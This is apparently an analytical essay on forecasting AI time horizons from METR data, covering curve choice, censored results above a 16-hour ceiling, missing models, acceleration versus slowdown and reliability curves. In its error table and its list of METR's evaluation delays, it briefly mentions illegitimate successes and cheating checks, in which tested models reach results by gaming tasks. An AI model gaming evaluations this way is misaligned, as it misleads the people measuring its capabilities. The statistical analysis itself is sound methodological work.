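log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here f converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the formula matches METR's. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All models share the same spline. Barry's version, which used a separate spline for each model, did not improve the predictions.

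They also built a second version with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty. In this version, tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, related tasks can be hard or easy together, and repeated attempts at a task need not be independent.

To compare the methods, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both new versions beat the straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy, and that line beat METR's standard method on 11 of them. The new versions' gains came mainly from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the straight line and the new curves nearly coincide, so using the curves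 barely changes the starting point of a forecast.

The fitted f does change the meaning of earlier progress. Because it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can move a model's 50% time horizon across most of that range. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 15-minute time horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute time horizon, whatever the length of the task. Elsewhere on the scale, similar proportional increases in time horizon came with much larger improvements.

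Nguyen and Fithian accept that the growth METR reports is exponential, and their estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published time horizons. But they think METR may be measuring ability on a scale that only looks like human time. If so, a forecaster can extend the line as a trend in ability, but needs a further assumption to convert it into hours of work, especially beyond the suite's longest tasks.

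The table compares the errors, with directions that refer to METR's 50% time horizons.

| Source of error | Direction | Size | Effect on level | Effect on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation mistake, now corrected | Too high for strong models | Up to 20% | Largest for recent models | Growth looked slightly too fast |
| Choice of curve | Probably too high | Up to 35% | Largest near the top of the suite | Recent growth may look too fast |
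| Random noise in human times | Too high near the top of the suite | About 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | Small before Opus 4.5 | Recent growth may look too fast |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Too low | Correction adds 28% to 47% | Raises time horizons | Doubling time moves by under 10% |
| Same error in all human times | Either way | Factor of 2.3 | Equal for all models | None |
| Stronger testers on harder tasks | Too low for long tasks | Unknown | Largest for the newest models | Growth looks too slow |
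| Counting illegitimate successes | Too high | At least 16% of successes on tasks over eight hours | Largest for the newest models | Recent growth looks too fast |
| Assuming equal steps in difficulty | Either way | Sometimes outside METR's 95% interval | Largest for time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes | Equal multiples can be unequal gains |

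## Fitting a trend when the newest results are lower bounds or missing

A forecaster who extends a trend in time horizons has to decide how to treat models above the measurement ceiling. They can enter the ceiling as the measured value, leave the models out, use the reported estimates, or record only that the values lie above the ceiling. In the example below, this choice alone can change a projection one year ahead almost sixfold.

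### Six models and a ceiling of 16 hours

Suppose the best models' true time horizons are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours at months 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so they double every four months. The test can't measure time horizons above 16 hours. The forecaster wants to project the time horizon at month 32, a year after the last model. If growth continues at the same rate, it will be 512 hours.

Analysts usually fit the trend to the logarithms of the time horizons, which here are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in base 2. If x is the release month, y is the logarithm, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the least-squares slope is:

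b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. The true values give b = 70/280 = 0.25 and the correct doubling time of four months.

If the forecaster enters 16 hours for the last two models, the logarithms become 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The top of the fraction falls from 70 to 44, the doubling time rises to 6.4 months, and the projection for month 32 drops to 88 hours. The last model accounts for 20 of the 26-point drop in the top of the fraction, because it is furthest from the average date and has the largest error. The problem gets worse with time. If two more models arrive at months 24 and 28 and the forecaster records both as 16 hours, the fitted doubling time rises to 9.9 months, although real progress has not slowed.

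Leaving out the last two models causes no error here because the other four lie exactly on the true line, so the fit still gives four months and 512 hours. Using the reported estimates also works if they happen to be right. But real measurements contain errors, and both treatments then cause problems.

### Why leaving out high results lowers the slope

Suppose each measured time horizon is equally likely to be half or double the true one, and the forecaster drops every measurement above 16 hours. The month-12 model, whose true horizon is 16 hours, gets a measurement of either 8 or 32 hours, and only the 8 stays in the data. The month-16 model gets either 16 or 64 hours, and only the 16 stays. The month-20 model's measurement is always above 16 hours, so it never appears. Every remaining result from the last three models is therefore half its true value, while the errors for the first three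 still balance out.

Averaged over all the possible outcomes, dropping results reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.196, a doubling time of 5.1 months. The typical projection for month 32 is about 173 hours, a third of the true figure. Entering the ceiling as the value does worse on the same data, with a doubling time of 6.5 months and a projection of about 79 hours. Collecting more models would not remove the bias caused by dropping results, because near the ceiling the rule always keeps results that err low and discards those that err high.

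A similar problem arises when an analyst drops whole tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model did so well on short-answer tasks that a standard fit gave a time horizon of 150 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its performance did not vary between questions reduced the estimate to 9.2 minutes. According to the post, this is probably too low because the exclusion removes every saturated benchmark. Adding made-up longer tasks gave about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The model's answers were the same in all three cases, so the sixteenfold range comes entirely from how the analysis handled the top of the test's range.

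Using the reported estimate avoids this selection, but it gives the least reliable measurements a lot of influence. In the six-model example, suppose the first five values are exact and the last is wrong by a factor of four. If the last model is measured at 256 hours instead of 64, the doubling time is 3.1 months and the projection is about 1,900 hours. If it is measured at 16 hours, the doubling time is 5.6 months and the projection is 137 hours. Random errors in the human times also tend to inflate estimates near the ceiling, so the errors there are not symmetrical.

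The effect is largest over short periods. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the published estimates for the two imply a doubling time of about two months. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 implies no growth, and the upper end implies a doubling about every three weeks, but this range overstates the uncertainty because the two models' errors are correlated.

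### Recording the result as censored

A result is censored when a forecaster knows only that it lies beyond a limit. Tobit regression, which the economist James Tobin introduced in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (1958), fits a line to such data. Tobin applied it to household spending on durable goods, which cannot go below zero and was zero for many households. The method works equally well for an upper limit.

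The model assumes a straight line with normally distributed errors:

y = a + b × x + error

Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the measured time horizon, a is the line's height at month 0, and s is the standard deviation of the errors, in doublings. The likelihood is the probability of all the forecaster's observations under a given line, calculated as a product with one factor for each AI model. The best fit is the line that maximizes the likelihood.

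For a measurement below the ceiling, the factor is:

(1/s) × φ((y − a − b × x) / s)

The function φ is the normal bell curve. The part in brackets is the distance from the measurement to the line, in standard deviations, so the factor is largest when the line passes through the point. Ordinary least squares uses only factors of this kind.

For a result above the ceiling, the factor is:

1 − Φ((c − a − b × x) / s)

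Here c is the logarithm of the ceiling (4 for 16 hours), and Φ gives the probability that a normal error falls below a given value. The whole factor is the probability that a model released in month x would measure above 16 hours. It is close to one if the line is well above the ceiling at that date, one half if the line is at the ceiling, and close to zero if the line is well below it. The result therefore counts against lines that are too low, but hardly affects the choice between lines that are well above the ceiling.

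The likelihood is the product of all the factors. In practice, software adds their logarithms and searches for the values of a, b and s that maximize the sum.

Suppose s is half a doubling in the example. About 95% of measurements then fall within a factor of two of the line, which matches METR's usual margin. Under the true line, the month-16 model has a 98% chance of measuring above 16 hours, and the month-20 model has an almost 100% chance. Under the flattened line, which has a 6.4-month doubling time, the chances are 45% and 87%. That line also misses the first four points, so the method rejects it.

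The table compares the treatments on two sets of data. In the noisy set, the measured value is 8 hours instead of 16 for the month-12 model and 64 hours instead of 32 for the month-16 model. The other measurements are exact.

| Treatment of results above 16 hours | Exact data: doubling time | Exact data: month 32 | Noisy data: doubling time | Noisy data: month 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 16 hours | 6.4 months | 88 hours | 6.7 months | 70 hours |
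| Leave out | 4.0 months | 512 hours | 5.7 months | 111 hours |
| Use the reported estimate | 4.0 months | 512 hours | 3.8 months | 637 hours |
| Record as censored | 4.0 months | 540 hours | 4.9 months | 194 hours |

The reported estimates do best here only because the example makes them as accurate above the ceiling as below it, which a forecaster cannot assume. Among the treatments that don't rely on those estimates, the censored fit comes closest on the noisy data, but it is still far too low. The month-12 measurement was low by chance, and the two results of "more than 16" are only weak evidence of that. With many models and a correct description of the errors, a censored fit would converge to the true slope, whereas a fit that drops the high results would not.

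When a result is reported as "at least 16 hours", the true value may still be lower, as the interval for Claude Mythos Preview shows. The method allows for this as long as s includes measurement error, because the factor then describes where the measurement fell, not where the true value lies.

A forecaster can use the censored factor only for a model that someone tested. If an evaluator publishes only the results below a limit and doesn't disclose how many others there were, the forecaster should divide each measured factor by Φ((c − a − b × x) / s), the probability that a model released at that date would have a result below the limit. This corrects for the missing high results without counting them, although the estimate will be very uncertain with only a handful of models.

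### Fitting task results and release dates together

Recording a model as "above 16 hours" discards information. A model that barely passed the ceiling and one that solved nearly everything get the same entry. Where an evaluator publishes the result of every attempt, as METR does, a forecaster can skip the separate time horizons and fit the trend to the attempts themselves:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

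log₂ h = a + b × x + u

The first line is METR's success curve, in the same symbols as before. The second makes the time horizon h depend on release month x, and u is how far a particular model is ahead of or behind the trend. The analyst estimates the success curve, the trend and the typical size of u in a single fit. A model with few failures on long tasks then has less influence on the slope, because many values of h fit its results about equally well.

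METR's standard analysis has two stages and uses release dates only when plotting the results. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their alternative curves the same way, but one of their versions already allows for related tasks and for repeated attempts that tend to agree. A forecaster who added the second line to that version would have most of what a joint fit needs. A joint fit without those allowances would make the trend look far more certain than it is.

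Suppose a model solves eight of ten unrelated tasks that each take people 16 hours, and that β is 0.6. This result is nearly seven times as probable with a time horizon of 64 hours as with one of 16 hours, but less than twice as probable as with one of 256 hours. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the model's time horizon is above the ceiling, and a little evidence about how far above.

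If the model solves all ten, the joint fit will still give a finite value, because the second line makes values near the trend more likely. That value comes mostly from the earlier models' results, so a forecaster should not treat it as fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

Neither a censored fit nor a joint fit can reveal a change of pace that happened above the range of the tasks. In the six-model example, suppose growth changed after month 12. The last two results would read "more than 16 hours" in each of these cases:

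| Doubling time after month 12 | True value at month 16 | True value at month 20 | True value at month 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 23 hours | 32 hours | 91 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 2 months | 64 hours | 256 hours | 16,384 hours |

A censored fit gives the same projection for all three. A joint fit might separate them slightly by how often the models failed, but only by assuming that the success curve keeps its shape beyond the longest tasks. Both methods assume a straight line, and more careful statistics cannot replace results on longer tasks.

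### Models with no result at all

A censored result contains some information, because someone tested the model and found it above the limit, but a missing result may contain none. In August 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. Entering them as "above 16 hours" would be a guess, since METR had not published any finding about them.

Whether a forecaster can safely ignore missing results depends on why they are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out the condition. Roughly, an analyst can ignore the cause if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has observed, such as the release date. If that chance depends on the missing value itself, the remaining data are biased. For example, skipping a model because the evaluator's staff are busy with another project causes little bias, but skipping models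 because they are too capable to measure makes the fitted trend too low.

METR gives several reasons for its gaps, and they point in different directions:

- Its capacity is limited. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because of failures, repeats and checks for cheating. Delays of this kind need not have anything to do with how capable a model is.
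- It gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. This probably favours strong models, so the missing ones would tend to be weaker.
- It publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate "that we can stand behind". A model above the ceiling is less likely to meet that standard, so the missing ones would tend to be stronger.

The timing suggests that the ceiling is part of the reason the three models have no time horizon. METR added Mythos Preview on the day it announced the ceiling, then added no other models before August. But METR does not say that the ceiling is the reason.

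*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, raises a different selection problem, arguing that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. METR's list of updates does not fully support this, since it includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that METR added on the same day as the much stronger GPT-5. The post also argues that METR's assumption of a logistic curve leads almost automatically to a steady doubling time. The curve does turn a few extra solved tasks into a large increase in hours, but it does not use dates, so it cannot by itself make the increases arrive at regular intervals.

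When the reason for a missing result is uncertain, a forecaster can fill the gap with a low value and then a high one, and see how much the forecast changes. For a trend in the best available model, the natural low value is the existing record, because a missing model weaker than the record would leave the best available time horizon unchanged. There is no natural high value, so the forecaster has to choose one and state it.

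Suppose no one tested the models from months 16 and 20 in the six-model example. The low value for both is 16 hours, which gives the same 6.4-month doubling time and 88-hour projection as before. For the high values, suppose the growth rate doubled after month 12, which puts the two models at 64 and 256 hours. The fitted doubling time is then 2.9 months, and the projection is about 3,000 hours. The range is wide, but some questions have the same answer at both ends. Both fits put the best models above 40 hours by month 32, so a forecast about week-long tasks does not depend on the missing results. A forecast about month-long tasks does depend on them, because about 167 hours lies between the two projections.

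Where a gap falls in the series matters as much as how many models are missing. If a better test had measured every model except the one from month 8, filling that gap with 16 hours instead of 4 would change the projection for month 32 only from 509 to 515 hours, because the later models also constrain the trend. The three models missing from METR's page were all near the end of its series, where a gap affects the projection most.

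### An October 2026 projection that omits high results

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, use METR's data to estimate when customers might be able to build software they now buy. They fit straight lines to the logarithms of the best models' time horizons and follow METR's rule of omitting any model with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours. Time horizons double every 129 days in their trend since 2023 (95% interval 102 to 154 days), and more slowly in their trend since 2019.

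| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% reliability | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 167 hours at 50% reliability | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% reliability | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% reliability | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The rule seems to have removed only one model, almost certainly Mythos Preview, which has an estimate of 17.4 hours and a release date in April 2026. Extrapolating back from the December date at 129 days per doubling puts the fitted line at about 11 hours in April, so the omitted estimate is nearly three months ahead of the line. Restoring the model would move the crossing dates by less than that, because the line is also fitted to all the earlier models. It would probably bring the 40-hour date forward by a few weeks. A censored fit would also raise the line, because if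 s is half a doubling, a line at 11 hours gives only about a 14% chance of a measurement above 16 hours.

The omission is harder to justify at 80% reliability. Malo and colleagues report an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for the same model, well inside the range of METR's tasks, so the 16-hour ceiling is no reason to leave it out. The curve's shape makes 80% figures uncertain, but that applies to all the models. The published dates imply that the 80% line was at roughly two hours in April 2026, below this model's 3.1 hours, so omitting the model also makes the projected dates later.

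The rule would have done more harm if METR had kept adding models to the series. The fitted line passes 16 hours in about June or July 2026. After that, the rule would exclude any new leading model on or ahead of the trend, because it would be above the ceiling, but might still include one that fell behind, which would pull the line down. A forecaster who kept updating the fit would see progress appear to slow regardless of how capable the new models were.

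The date ranges in the paper do not account for this problem. The faster trend's range for reaching the 167-hour threshold at 50% reliability is April 2027 to February 2028. Malo and colleagues calculate this range by resampling the models in the fit, so it cannot reflect a model they left out. They note that it also excludes uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. To check an earlier trend, they fitted a line to the leading models from 2023 and 2024. All eight later models were above the line, with a median of 3.6 times the predicted value. If a ceiling had hidden those eight results, it would have been impossible to detect the error from the earlier data.

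GPT-6 Astra, which can finish week-long tasks according to the report that Faisal relays, came out in September, about three months before the 40-hour date that Malo and colleagues projected. Mythos Preview had been ahead of their line by a similar amount in April. The comparison is rough, because the November figure is second-hand and comes from a suite with longer tasks, but it suggests that the omitted result reflected faster progress and not just measurement noise.

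## Choosing a curve beyond the longest measured tasks

A forecaster can extend a trend fitted to past models in two directions. Extending it forward in time requires an assumption about how fast models will improve. Extending it to longer tasks or higher reliability levels requires an assumption about how success depends on the task. METR's chart combines both extensions in one line, so a forecaster can easily make the second assumption without noticing.

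### Three curves from one starting point

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and time horizons have been doubling every 131 days. The table shows three ways the trend could continue. In the steady case, the doubling time stays at 131 days. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the slowing case, the doubling time rises immediately to 196 days, METR's figure for the whole period since 2019.

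| Time from now | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31 hours | 42 hours | 43 hours |
| 1 year | 58 hours | 110 hours | 137 hours |
| 2 years | 210 hours | 760 hours | 3,400 hours |

After a year, the accelerating curve is only about 25% above the steady one, which is less than the usual error in a single measurement. After two years, it is more than four times as high. The choice between steady and accelerating growth therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next few months but almost entirely determines a forecast for 2029.

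The accelerating curve is an example of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter. In this version, the doublings take 131 days, 118 days, 106 days and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 1,310 days. A forecaster who adopts this curve therefore predicts that the time horizon will pass every finite length within about 3.6 years.

### Why METR fits a steady exponential

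METR found in its 2025 paper that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. But the comparison covered models released up to March 2025, so it included little of the faster growth since 2024. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with new ones from Time Horizon 1.1, the long-run doubling time did not change, but the exponential fitted slightly less well.

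A logistic curve over time starts like an exponential and then levels off at a maximum. (This use of the logistic function is separate from the one that relates success to task length.) METR also rejects this curve, because it has seen no sign of levelling off and because the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where the maximum is.

The growth rate of a logistic curve shows how serious the problem is:

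growth rate = r × (1 − h/L)

Here h is the current time horizon, L is the maximum and r is the growth rate at the start. If r corresponds to a doubling time of 131 days and h is 16 hours, the current doubling time is 142 days with a maximum of 200 hours and 132 days with a maximum of 2,000 hours. Both fall within Malo and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, which is 102 to 154 days, so the data cannot distinguish between two maximums that differ by a factor of ten. This is a good reason not to estimate a maximum from the chart, but it isn't evidence that no maximum exists.

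In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling to METR's data. The curves describe ability, so the straight line corresponds to steady exponential growth in hours. Moss concluded that forecasts vary greatly with the shape and that the data provide little evidence about which one is right, so the choice depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

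### Reasons to expect acceleration

One argument for superexponential growth is that if a model could reliably do projects that take a person ten years, it is hard to see what further skill it would need for projects that take 160. Yet under steady exponential growth, going from ten years to 160 would take as long as going from one hour to 16, because both are four doublings. If models at some point have nothing more to learn about working on long projects, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any steady exponential. We can't tell from this argument when the faster growth would start, so a forecaster can accept it and still expect steady exponential growth up to tasks of a month or a year.

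AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's findings from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate still changed the forecasts of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo,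 who expected the fastest progress among them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

Growth is superexponential only if the pace of progress keeps rising, since a pace that doubles once and stays there gives a steeper exponential. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a process with three links, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so progress would still depend on the supply of computing power.

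The track record of accelerating forecasts is mixed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described progress speeding up through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in August that it was 70% to 90%. Steady extrapolation has also missed, though. When Malo and colleagues checked an earlier trend, they found that it had predicted progress that was too slow.

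### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The main argument for a slowdown is that the fast growth since 2024 came from a source that companies can use up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the release of Time Horizon 1.1, estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The post suggests that the cause may be reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded.

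Companies at first used only a small part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part quickly without increasing the total. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can multiply that share by ten only twice before it reaches 100%. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. According to the post, this limit will probably bring back the seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, and a similar return is likely if recent gains came mainly from letting models use more compute while they work.

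After a slowdown of this kind, the time horizon would keep growing, more slowly, from the level it had already reached. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes that level about ten times as high as the old trend would have. A forecaster who expects the old pace to return should therefore start from the newest reliable estimate, because going back to the line fitted since 2019 would mean assuming that models lose abilities they already have.

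Total computing power may also grow more slowly. According to the post, the current expansion cannot last much beyond 2030, because each further increase would cost trillions of dollars. This slowdown matters most for forecasts about the 2030s, while the argument about reinforcement learning applies to the next year or two.

A commenter on the post noted that 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their old growth rate after OpenAI's o3, while 50% time horizons kept rising quickly. That would fit the predicted slowdown. But this was before METR corrected its fitting mistake in March. The mistake had lengthened strong models' 50% time horizons and shortened their 80% ones, so it probably explains part of the gap.

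The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a faster pace. The post allowed for this outcome, suggesting that models with six-month time horizons might double the speed of research inside AI companies and bend the curve upwards. METR estimated a speed-up of about that size, most of it due to AI, when the best public model was reportedly finishing tasks about a week long. If both figures are roughly right, the feedback began at a much shorter time horizon than the post expected. A return to slower growth in 2027 is still possible, but a forecaster should now give it less weight than in early 2026.

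### Data that could tell the curves apart

In the example with a 16-hour starting point, the slowing curve falls one doubling behind the steady curve after about 13 months, and the accelerating curve gets one doubling ahead after about 18 months. One doubling is METR's usual margin of error for a single model, so a forecaster would need roughly that long to notice the difference from one result. A forecaster with results from several models would notice it sooner, especially if the models all attempted the same tasks. But by month 18 the steady curve reaches about 290 hours, so the test would need tasks that take people several work weeks.

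The 80% time horizon is useful here because it is much shorter, at 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and so will remain measurable for longer. If the pace of progress changes, its growth should change pace too. Its level depends heavily on the choice of success curve, so a forecaster should use one curve for all the models and look only at the trend.

Analysts also need to compare the right curves. To test for acceleration, the research group Epoch AI fitted a wide range of curves to the logarithms of METR's time horizons, including a straight line with at most one break, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. On this scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and an exponential means a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The line with a break is particularly important because a single switch to faster growth, such as one caused by the arrival of reinforcement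 learning, can look like continuous acceleration if the only alternative is one straight line. The two lead to very different forecasts, because the new doubling time stays constant after a break.

Evidence about what drives progress may arrive before the curves separate. If the argument for a slowdown is right, capability growth should fall back towards the growth rate of computing power once reinforcement learning uses a large share of that computing power. If AI-driven research can keep progress accelerating, it should do so even at a company whose computing power has stopped growing. Companies know how they divide their computing power, but they publish little about it.

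### Tasks longer than a day

Forecasting a time horizon in hours requires knowing both how fast models will improve and how human time relates to difficulty for tasks that no one has built yet. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation they found within METR's range may not continue for longer tasks. They illustrate this with a hypothetical curve that follows their fit to METR's tasks up to one day, then an invented continuation that shows how the relation might change.

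A rough calculation shows how much this could affect a forecast. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 24 hours, and ability keeps growing at the rate that has doubled time horizons every 131 days. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of work, takes 2.8 doublings.

| How difficulty rises beyond 24 hours | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Half as fast per doubling of human time | 6 months |
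| As fast as before | 12 months |
| Twice as fast per doubling of human time | 24 months |

The models improve at the same rate in all three rows. On METR's chart, however, the first row would look like a sudden acceleration and the last like a slowdown. A bend in the chart can therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in the speed of AI research.

The argument about ten-year and 160-year projects implies that difficulty almost stops rising with length once tasks are long enough. AI-assisted research would produce superexponential growth by making ability itself grow faster, so that acceleration should also show up on other measures of ability. A forecaster can expect one kind of acceleration without expecting the other. Difficulty might instead rise steeply once tasks are long enough to require collaboration, which would bend the curve the other way.

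Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the estimated difficulty of each task against its human time. The plot would show any flat or steep stretch, which a method that assumes a straight line cannot reveal. But it requires results on the longer tasks. Until an evaluator has them, a forecaster can only try several slopes beyond one day, as in the table, and report how far the forecast date moves.

### From 50% reliability to 90%

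Many forecasts concern work that a model must get right much more than half the time. A forecaster who has only a 50% time horizon can convert it to a horizon for a higher success rate, but the result depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The simplest assumption, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), is that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The model's chance of completing a task then falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

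If H is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

p = 0.5^(t/H)

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the time horizon at any reliability level p:

t = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

ln(0.9) is −0.105 and ln(0.5) is −0.693, so the 90% time horizon is 0.15 times the 50% time horizon. If the 50% time horizon is 16 hours, the 90% time horizon is about 2.4 hours.

The Weibull curve, another standard tool for studying how long things last, lets the risk of failure change during the task:

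p = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

If the shape k is 1, the risk is constant. Below 1 the risk falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. The time horizon at reliability p is then:

t = H × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

With k at 0.6, the 90% time horizon is about 0.04 (0.152^1.67) times the 50% horizon. The same 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 90% horizon of about 40 minutes.

| Success curve for a model with H = 16 hours | 80% time horizon | 90% time horizon | Success on 64-hour tasks |
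|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | about 40 minutes | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, if the 80% time horizon is a fifth of H | 3.2 hours | 75 minutes | 23% |

If time horizons double every 131 days, models would reach 90% reliability on 16-hour tasks about a year after they reach 50% under the constant rate, or about 20 months after under the Weibull curve. Both estimates assume that the ratio between the 50% and 90% time horizons stays the same as models improve. METR expects trends at higher reliability levels to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other.

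Ord chose a constant failure rate in 2025 because it fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicted that a model's 80% time horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% time horizon. The published figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Human results already did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was over 20%.

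In February 2026 Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate, after someone fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model. A k below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the models' values of k cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed as models improved, while the value for people is about 0.37. People would therefore do better than models with the same 50% time horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones.

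METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. The two curves give 99% time horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and Ord concludes that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain. For 90% time horizons, giving the range from the table is more honest than choosing one curve.

### What a success curve cannot show

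Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that differences between tasks can produce a curve with k below 1. The data therefore do not support the interpretation that models become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, for example because they have understood the problem by then.

For example, suppose a model's half-life is 64 hours on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half, and the risk is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, the model completes about 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 12-hour result would give 6% at 48 hours. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the risk falls during a task, even though it is constant within each one. Ord mentioned this possibility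 in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao proves that METR's curve is ambiguous whenever its 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% time horizon. The curve could then come entirely from tasks whose risk of failure stays constant throughout but differs from task to task, or it could come from tasks whose risk rises as they go on. The ratio for Mythos Preview is about 0.18, so its curve fits both explanations, and measuring it more precisely would not distinguish between them.

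Repeated attempts at the same task help indicate how much tasks differ in difficulty, because if they differ greatly, a model that succeeds once will usually succeed again. Zhao reanalysed METR's attempts this way and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. Zhao found evidence of rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models in the Time Horizon 1.1 data, but for none when using only tasks that people had timed.

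That analysis assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic steps with two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all the steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them right in 573. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. In three further experiments, the opening steps were also harder when the task was longer. If METR's long tasks work the same way, the apparent rise in risk could come from harder beginnings. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure its size in METR's data.

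Zhao recommends that evaluators record at fixed checkpoints whether each attempt is still correct, and build shorter and longer versions of tasks with comparable beginnings. The results would affect forecasts beyond the longest measured tasks. If the risk of failure really falls during a task, a model's advantage on long tasks should carry over to new ones. But if the slow decline in success comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks, success on 100-hour tasks will depend on which ones the evaluator builds.

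### The horizon requirement in a timeline model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, shows how these choices combine. It predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the original version, the forecaster had to state which 80% time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The model used that time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for algorithmic improvements.

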